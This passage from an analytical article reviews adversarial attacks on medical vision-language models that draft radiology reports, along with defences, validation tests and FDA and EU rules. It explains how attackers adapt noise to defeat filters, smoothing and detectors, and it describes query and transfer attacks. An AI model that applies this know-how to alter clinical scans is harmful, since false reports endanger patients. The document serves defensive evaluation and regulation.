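No one has publicly documented a case of an adversarial perturbation reaching a clinical model and changing a patient's report. According to Healthcare in Europe, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee and is the white paper's first author, said in 2026 that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Attackers do break into imaging practices, however. Hardner describes several breaches in 2025, including one at a North Carolina group that later closed and sold to a local hospital group.

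Decoy servers haven't caught anyone altering medical images. Yaben and colleagues ran imitation DICOM servers for 324 days, and most visitors who tested the connection never requested any data. The researchers suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left.

The lack of cases is probably due in part to how few hospitals yet use models that draft reports. An altered image would also be easy to miss. A radiologist who deletes a false nodule from a draft has little reason to compare the file with the one that left the scanner, and without a digital signature the hospital may have no way to do so.

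## Defences and how they were tested

Researchers have tried to protect medical models by training them on attacked images, cleaning each image before the model reads it, detecting altered images, and proving that small changes can't alter an answer. Hospitals can also take precautions that don't change the model, such as having the scanner digitally sign its images. Most tests of these defences on medical VLMs are limited because the attacker didn't know the defence was there.

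### Attackers who know about the defence

Suppose a hospital blurs every X-ray before the model reads it, and write D for the blur. An attacker who ignores the defence computes noise that makes a false sentence likely for x + δ, and the blur then removes much of that noise. An attacker who knows about the blur puts it inside the calculation and chooses δ to minimise

L(D(x + δ)).

The resulting noise still causes false findings after the image is blurred. If the defence is random, such as resizing the image by a random amount, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws. If the defence blocks the gradient, as rounding does, the attacker can replace it with a similar smooth function. Researchers call a test against such an attacker an adaptive test.

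The UCLA pathology team's blur protected the models only until the researchers ran an adaptive test. This outcome is common outside medicine too. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that attackers have broken most defences that rest on experiments alone. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) repeats a warning that many defences gave a false sense of security because they only obscured the gradient.

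A test that ignores the defence can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it works.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers look for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

the largest L(θ, x + δ) for any δ within the perturbation budget.

For each image, PGD finds noise that makes the current model as unlikely as possible to give the correct answer. The developers then adjust the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the noise, and repeat the process with new noise. Every PGD step requires a gradient calculation, so training takes several times as much computation. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that such methods usually make models somewhat less accurate on clean images.

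Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, applied this to Qwen3-VL, using about 89,000 medical image-question pairs from eight types of imaging. They trained one version to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first. They rewarded the second version for good reasoning, and in that stage the attacker chose noise to lower the reward.

| Version of Qwen3-VL (4 billion parameters) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
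|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary training, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary training, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial training, direct answers | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial training, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training raises the direct-answer model's error rate on unaltered images from 4.6% to 7.2%. Only patients whose images are attacked benefit, so by these figures the training increases the total number of correct answers only if attackers alter more than about 1 image in 22. A hospital might still accept the higher error rate, since a false diagnosis chosen by an attacker could do more harm than several random errors.

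Pramana and colleagues computed the noise on the defended model itself, so the attacker knew the defence. But they used only PGD on images, the same method as in training, and they acknowledge not trying other optimisation methods, altered text or attacks aimed at the reasoning. Their attack may also have been weak. A strong full-access attack should push accuracy towards zero, as it did with the medical classifiers, yet the model with no medical training and no defence still got 59.5% right under attack.

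They credit the reasoning for the extra two points under attack. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning makes the gradient less useful to the attacker, because the answer depends on text that the model writes afresh each time. An attack aimed at the reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

Developers can also harden the vision encoder alone. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀, and train E to keep

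‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

small for the worst noise within the budget. This needs no correct answers, and the language model can stay as it is because the features of clean images hardly change. It also directly opposes attacks that push features away from their original values. For medical models, *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried something milder, adapting an image-text matching model with a few examples of each type of image. Its error rates fell under ordinary corruptions of the image, which says little about computed noise.

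### The 2024 fine-tuning method

The "light-weight" method from Han and colleagues is meant for models whose training data an attacker has corrupted, which is not the problem its title suggests. To simulate this, they altered up to 30% of the images or captions in a radiology collection before training a CLIP model on it. They then trained a small network on the model's features, with extra loss terms that spread the information across the features and push the classes apart.

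With 20% of the images altered, the method raised the score on a chest X-ray task from 80.2 to 81.8 and on a medical question set from 81.8 to 83.0. With no altered images, it raised them from 81.2 to 82.5 and from 82.8 to 83.8, so most of the gain did not depend on adversarial noise. The noise also did limited damage. Without the method, altering 20% of the images lowered each score by 1.0 point, and altering 5% slightly improved some results.

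These scores come from ordinary test images. They show that the method doesn't reduce accuracy, but not that it would stop an attack on a new patient's scan, whether or not the attacker knew about the defence.

### Cleaning the image

A hospital can run every image through a filter meant to remove adversarial noise and keep the anatomy. *Medusa* tested four filters against its attack on report generators that look up similar past reports. The table gives the share of healthy chest X-rays for which the system still reported pneumonia.

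| Filter | How it works | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size by a random amount and fills the border | 52% | 51% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds brightness to fewer levels | 55% | 51% |
| ComDefend | Compresses the image with a neural network and rebuilds it | 57% | 44% |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then uses an image generator to remove it | 43% | 39% |

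The paper doesn't give the perturbation budget or name the retriever for these results, so the right baseline is uncertain. With a budget of 8/255 and no filters, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against LLaVA-Med and 70% against LLaVA, averaged over three retrievers. If the team used those settings, the filters stopped between a quarter and just under half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

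Rounding shows why a filter can remove so little of an attack. If software rounds brightness on a 0 to 255 scale to 16 evenly spaced levels, the levels are 17 apart. When the attacker raises pixels of varied brightness by 8, about 8 in every 17 round to the next level, which is 17 higher, and the rest round to the same level as before. The average change is still about 8, so in the linear model the attack keeps almost all of its strength.

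The team didn't report how the filters affected accuracy on unaltered X-rays. That matters most for DiffPure, the strongest of the four, because its image generator redraws fine detail and could in principle erase a small nodule or add a false one. The attack didn't take the filters into account, yet it still succeeded about half the time. These filters clearly aren't sufficient, and noise computed with a filter in mind would probably succeed more often.

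Ghosh and colleagues tested MedFocusLeak, their transfer attack on the image background, against ComDefend and added Gaussian noise. They used GPT-4 to score how much the attack changed the diagnosis. With the defences, the score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. A failed attack could score close to 0.32, so the defences may have removed most of the effect on BioMedLlama-Vision, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to defences.

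For GPT-5 and Gemini, the paper's discussion of defences cites only how similar the altered images are to the originals, which doesn't show whether the filters worked. It doesn't describe an attack that takes the filters into account, or how the filters affect correct diagnoses.

### Detecting altered images

Ma and colleagues also argued that attacks on medical images are easier to detect than attacks on photographs. Simple detectors using a classifier's internal features separated altered medical images from unaltered ones with an AUC above 98%. The researchers found that the noise pushed these features well away from those of normal images.

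That result comes from tests on classifiers, using standard attacks that don't try to evade a detector. If an attacker makes a healthy X-ray's features resemble those of a real patient with a nodule, the features move towards values that occur in ordinary clinical images, so the attack may be much harder to detect. The UCLA detector for pathology patches hasn't been tested against an attacker who knew about it either. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* notes that detectors and filters give no protection when they miss the perturbation.

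Detection doesn't change the model's accuracy, but false alarms take up staff time. At the UCLA detector's error rate on clean patches, a hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would get six or seven false alarms daily, even without any attacks.

### Provable bounds by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a single reading of the image with a vote. The software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

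g(x) = the answer y for which P[f(x + z) = y] is highest.

Here z is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A small change to x barely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If the winning answer has a share p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.9 becomes 1.28). The software estimates p from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious lower value, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Within the radius R, it covers every possible attack, including one by someone who knows about the smoothing.

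The radius is small, though. R limits the total length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, already heavy noise of 64 grey levels, R is 0.32. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12.2, which is 38 times the radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the whole image, the guarantee covers only about 0.2/255 per value. To cover 8/255 even with p = 0.999, σ would have to be almost four times the full brightness range, and the noise would hide the X-ray.

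Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Seferis and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image. At the 2.3 seconds per draft that Deepnoid claims, 10,000 drafts would take more than six hours on one machine. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss, but even 100 drafts would take nearly four minutes. The calculation must also be repeated for every new question from the doctor.

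### Why the bound doesn't fit a written report

The vote works only if answers from different noisy copies can match, as "nodule" and "no nodule" can. A VLM may word its report differently on every copy. If the software treats each wording as a separate answer, no wording wins more than half the votes and the defence gives no guarantee.

Seferis and colleagues' solution is to have a second language model group answers that mean the same thing, and then count votes by group. If the second model sorts answers wrongly with probability e, and the winning group's cautious share is q, the true share is at least

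(q − e) / (1 − 2e).

When q is above one half and e is below one half, this is never lower than q, so the software can safely use q without knowing e. The proof assumes only two groups and equally likely mistakes in both directions.

Those assumptions fit radiology reports poorly because a report contains many findings. Suppose a report has ten findings and each stays the same in 95% of noisy copies, independently of the others. All ten stay the same in only about 60% of copies, so the certified radius falls from 1.64σ for one finding to 0.25σ for the whole report. The hospital could instead certify one finding at a time, such as whether the report mentions a nodule. It would have to choose the findings in advance, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the nodule's size, location or the recommended follow-up.

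Smoothing guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same when the image changes by less than a certified radius. If the model reports a false nodule on the unaltered X-ray, smoothing can certify that it will keep reporting it within that radius. A word typed onto the image usually changes the pixels by far more than the radius allows, which puts it outside the guarantee.

Pramana and colleagues include smoothing in their design and mention certified robustness in their abstract, but their results section gives no certified radii or accuracy for the smoothed model. They write that the calculation is still computationally demanding for large VLMs. Seferis and colleagues tested their method against jailbreak-style attacks, not on medical reports. Neither study shows how many findings smoothing would cause a model to miss or invent.

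### Protection outside the model

A digital signature can reveal tampering without changes to the model. The scanner computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The AI service recomputes the code and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. If even one pixel has changed, the check fails. Knowing about the signature doesn't help an attacker who lacks the secret key.

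The AI service has to check the file's digital signature before windowing or resizing the scan, because those steps also change the pixels. A valid signature proves only that nobody changed the file after the scanner signed it, so it can't detect a clinic that perturbs a scan and then signs it. The larger obstacle is getting archives to use the signatures that DICOM already allows.

A hospital could also run a second model with a different vision encoder and flag any disagreement. This works best against weak transfer attacks. At a perturbation size of 2/255, *Medusa* succeeded only 14% of the time against the most resistant retriever, so an altered X-ray could have fooled both that system and a second one at most 14% of the time. At 32/255, its lowest success rate was 87%, so a second system would have helped much less.

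Ordinary errors would cause many more disagreements than attacks would. In the Seoul study, MedGemma reported a pleural effusion in a quarter of the patients without one. Two models that made this mistake at that rate, independently of each other, would disagree on 37.5% of such patients.

Comparing the draft report with an earlier scan catches omitted findings better than fabricated ones, because a large untreated mass rarely disappears between scans, whereas a new nodule may be real. An attacker with access to the archive could alter the earlier scan too, so the comparison needs a copy of that scan or a signed report stored elsewhere.

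Vendors can make query attacks harder by limiting how many images each user can submit and by hiding the model's word probabilities. Even with the 28 × 28 grid described earlier, testing every value in both directions takes 4,704 queries for one step. At a limit of 200 images a day, that would take more than three weeks. Random patterns need fewer queries, and an attacker could use several accounts, so vendors would also have to watch for long runs of nearly identical images. These limits don't affect a transfer attack, which needs only one submission, or a full-access attack on a model whose weights anyone can download.

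## What validation and regulation require

Manufacturers test a diagnostic product on scans from past patients, and regulators review the results before hospitals can buy it. These tests estimate how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary images, but however many ordinary images they include, they cannot show how the model will respond to an image that someone chose because the model fails on it.

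### What a clinical validation measures

The manufacturer runs the model on scans from patients whose diagnosis doctors have already established and counts its errors. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. A model that writes reports needs both figures for every finding, since it may detect fluid around the lung well and nodules poorly.

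Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is 0.0099. The manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1% of cases.

That conclusion holds only if future scans come from the same source as the 300. An attacker takes a scan and searches thousands of possible alterations for one that makes the model fail. The validation estimates

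P[ f(x) is wrong ] for a random scan x,

but the attacker's chance of success is

P[ f(x + δ) is wrong for at least one δ within the perturbation budget ].

The failure rate can be 0% on ordinary images and 100% under attack. In the linear example from the section on full-access attacks, a budget of 2/255 raised the log-odds of "there is a nodule" by 1.18. Suppose the 300 cases were healthy X-rays with log-odds between −1.1 and −0.1. The model would correctly clear all of them, but an attacker could make it report a nodule on every one. Testing 3,000 such X-rays would lower the bound on ordinary failures to 0.1% without making the attack any harder.

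If one attack fails on all 300 images, the 1% bound applies only to that attack, and a stronger one may still work. A measured attack success rate is therefore a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025 and marked "not for implementation", sets out what a manufacturer should submit for an AI product. In early 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's lower-priority "B-list" of guidance it planned to publish.

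Most of the draft's advice is about ordinary clinical validation. The FDA wants manufacturers to use independent test data that the developers haven't seen, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down by age, sex, scanner brand and other factors. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the product.

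The draft also recommends testing, where the risk justifies it, how well the model copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". A new type of scanner clearly counts as one. Whether deliberate noise counts is less clear, because the FDA covers attacks in a separate section on cybersecurity. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the threats in that section include data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model theft and "model evasion", in which someone alters an input so that the model classifies it wrongly. An adversarial perturbation fits that last description, though the FDA doesn't single out images or set a perturbation budget, a test method or an acceptable failure rate.

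The FDA issued its final general security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February 2026. It covers any device that contains software, even one that never connects to a network. Manufacturers should work out who might attack the device and how, assess the risks and test the protections. A manufacturer who did this carefully for a report-drafting product ought to think of altered scans. But security testers mostly look for ways to break into software or crash it, whereas a perturbed scan is a valid file that leads to a wrong report while the software runs normally.

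Neither document is legally binding, so a lot depends on what the FDA's reviewers ask. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to AI. Its examples are data management, data poisoning and access to personal data.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against attacks on the AI itself, including "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the article with this year's amendments.

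The article doesn't mention medical images or set a perturbation budget or maximum error rate. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but they are late, and the EU gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

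The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the EU to put the AI Act's requirements for medical technology into the existing device rules, but the EU made such a change only for machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices remain high-risk under the Act.

If a report drafter goes on the market before the 2028 date, the rules apply only once the manufacturer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Commission can also limit AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection.

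Until 2028, the main EU law for these products is the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the protection the software needs against unauthorised access. It doesn't mention adversarial inputs, so a manufacturer may have to test for them only if an assessor considers such tests part of the state of the art.

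### Which report-writing products regulators have authorised

South Korea's ministry has approved AIRead-CXR and M4CXR. The published evidence on AIRead includes its reader study and Lim and colleagues' comparison of five models. Neither study reported testing it on adversarially altered images, so neither shows what an attacker could make AIRead write.

In the United States, the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI when it issued the draft guidance, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). The breakthrough designations that Aidoc and Harrison.ai have since received don't permit sale. Much of the draft's advice on validation fits software that produces a label or measurement better than software that writes free text.

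### A scoring framework with 30,000 test cases

Researchers have proposed tests that go further than the regulators' guidance. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) is a framework for scoring how vulnerable medical VLMs are to attack. It uses more than 30,000 test cases generated from 5,000 public frontal chest X-rays. More than 27,000 are altered images, and about 3,000 are text attacks in ten categories, including prompt injection, requests for private patient data and pressure to sound certain. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude, score each answer from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability, and the total score determines the model's risk tier.

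The framework alters images with random noise, checkerboard patches, interference patterns, arrows and data hidden in the lowest bit of each pixel. It doesn't test optimised noise, and none of its changes uses the model's gradient. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the changes imperceptible, but a radiologist would surely notice up to 20 arrows on an X-ray. The score for visual jailbreaks rose by only 0.06 standard deviations under attack, compared with 0.74 for prompt injection. That small rise isn't evidence that a model would resist projected gradient descent.

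The scores are also hard to translate into patient risk. A rise measured in standard deviations doesn't show how many patients would get a false finding. Adding up the scores for eight kinds of vulnerability can hide a severe one. If a model invented a serious disease on every X-ray, it might score 4 for misinformation, 4 for its effect on medical decisions and 0 for everything else. Its total of 8 out of 32 would put it in the "moderate" tier.

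The comparison between models is doubtful too. Sadanandan and Behzadan selected the text attacks that worked best on Llama-3.2-11B, which then proved the most vulnerable of the five models they tested, with an average rise of 0.75 standard deviations against 0.32 for GPT-4o. Part of that gap probably comes from the selection. They also report inconsistent correlations between the judges, above 0.82 in one place and between 0.22 and 0.76 in another. The average disagreement they report reaches 6.32 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4.

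In one example, LLaVA-Med received an X-ray containing a hidden message and wrote that a feeding tube ended in the right side of the chest. The correct answer was the lower oesophagus, but the example doesn't include a baseline answer for the unaltered X-ray. The model might have made the same mistake without the message.

### Weighing errors by clinical risk

Tests of models that write reports also have to grade free text, and they should penalise a mistake about a collapsed lung more than one about an old rib fracture. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of a tumour reported as 4 cm instead of 8 cm, a one-digit error that could completely change the treatment. It also checks location, negation and whether the advice suits the type of scan.

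Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, built such weights into a metric for chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.2 lists the abnormal findings in the model's report and in a radiologist's reference report, then compares them. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, one that changes treatment but isn't urgent 0.5, a minor one 0.25 and an expected one, such as age-related wear in the spine, 0. The basic score is

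S = (C − F) / W,

where C is the credit for correct findings, F is the total weight of false findings and W is the total weight of the findings in the reference. When F exceeds C, the score becomes −A / (1 + A), with A = F − C, so it never falls below −1. A healthy patient's report scores 1 if it contains no false findings of any weight, and −F / (1 + F) otherwise.

The table gives the scores these formulas produce in simple cases. A tension pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with trapped air that presses on the heart, and it can kill within minutes.

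| Patient | Model's report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Normal | 1 |
| Healthy | False nodule | −0.33 |
| Healthy | False tension pneumothorax | −0.50 |
| Nodule | Normal | 0 |
| Tension pneumothorax | Normal | 0 |
| Nodule | Nodule on the wrong side | 0.50 |
| Tension pneumothorax | Tension pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.67 |

The score separates the two false findings by severity, but when the patient has only one finding, dividing by W cancels its weight, so missing a tension pneumothorax and missing a nodule both score 0. Averages of this score therefore couldn't distinguish an attack that hides emergencies from one that hides minor findings. The score also penalizes wrong-side errors surprisingly lightly. Some of MedFocusLeak's false reports swapped "left" for "right", and a doctor who believed such a report could put a chest drain into the healthy side.

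Baharoon and colleagues also counted errors with the same weights but without the division. On 50 cases graded by six radiologists, this weighted count correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for the score. An attack study would do better to use the weighted count and to count false and missing findings separately.

The metric covers only chest X-rays, and it treats the reference report as correct, so it penalises a model for finding something the radiologist overlooked. The team didn't test it on reports from attacked images, but a language model had added or removed findings in some of the validation reports, which is close to what a successful attack produces.

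### What an adequate test would report

An adequate test would first measure the model's errors on unaltered images from the same patients whose images the testers later attack. The testers should run every image at least twice to measure how much the model's reports on the same image ordinarily vary.

They would then attack the product as hospitals use it, by altering the stored scan and letting the software window, resize and encode it, instead of adding noise directly to the network's input. Testing several perturbation budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, would show where the model starts to fail. The manufacturer has the weights, so it can run a full-access attack that accounts for its own filters. It should also run a transfer attack from public encoders, which is closer to what an outsider could do. Random noise of the same strength would show how much of the damage comes from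 optimisation, and typing a false diagnosis on the image would show whether an attacker needs noise at all.

Testers should report fabricated and omitted findings separately, because an attack can increase fabrications without changing the overall error rate. Suppose a model reads X-rays from 100 healthy patients and 100 patients with a nodule. On unaltered images, it reports a nodule in 10 of the healthy patients and misses the nodule in 30 of the others. An attack that pushes every report towards "nodule" might change those numbers to 38 and 2. The model makes 40 errors in both cases, so its accuracy stays at 80%, but nearly four times as many healthy patients are wrongly reported to have a nodule.

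The test also needs about 385 images of each kind to measure a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Shiroshima and Takemoto calculated their rates from 18 images.

A false report usually harms a patient only if the doctor acts on it, so validation should include the doctor's final decision. Manufacturers often run reader studies for the FDA and could add cases with reports the model drafted from attacked images.

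Every new version of the model needs a new attack test with newly computed noise. An update changes the weights, so old noise may stop working while new noise works better than before. Changes to the surrounding software, such as the resizing step, matter too. In its draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe any differences between the version they tested and the version they release. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let manufacturers get certain updates approved in advance, along with the method for validating them. An attack test could be part of that method.

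### Should regulators require worst-case tests?

Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that even their framework, which doesn't compute gradients, may cost too much for smaller groups. A manufacturer could probably afford the computing for the test, though. Attacking 770 images at three budgets with 200 steps each takes 462,000 gradient calculations. If each takes one second, which is a guess, one machine would finish in a little over five days. The reader study would cost more. Ten radiologists who each read 200 cases twice, at two minutes per reading, would spend about 133 hours.

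Critics could also call the assumed attacker unrealistic, because vendors keep their weights private, nobody has documented a clinical attack, and someone inside a hospital's network could simply edit the report. Full-access attacks also succeed so often against undefended models that a figure near 100% would hardly distinguish one product from another. These are good reasons not to judge a product by a single full-access result, but they apply less to a test that starts with the stored scan and includes transfer attacks, which would show how much of the danger remains when the attacker lacks the weights.

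The most serious objection to robustness requirements is that ordinary errors harm many more patients than attacks do, and defending against attacks can cause more of those errors. Pramana and colleagues' adversarial training reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 1 image in 22. A rule that set a maximum attack success rate could push manufacturers to use such training even when attacks are rarer than that.

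Regulators can require the test without setting a pass mark. Manufacturers would publish the results, and hospitals could respond with measures that don't make the model less accurate, such as digital signatures or having the radiologist read the image before seeing the model's draft report. An error chosen by an attacker can do more harm than an ordinary one, but even if it did ten times as much, attackers would still have to alter about 1 image in 200 before adversarial training did more good than harm.

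The requirement could also depend on how hospitals use the product. The FDA already scales its testing recommendations to risk. If a radiologist reads every image before seeing the draft report, a transfer test and a review of the scan's route through the hospital might be enough. Testing with the full set of attacks makes most sense for a product that sends reports straight to patients or clears normal scans without a radiologist, because a false report might reach the patient unchecked.
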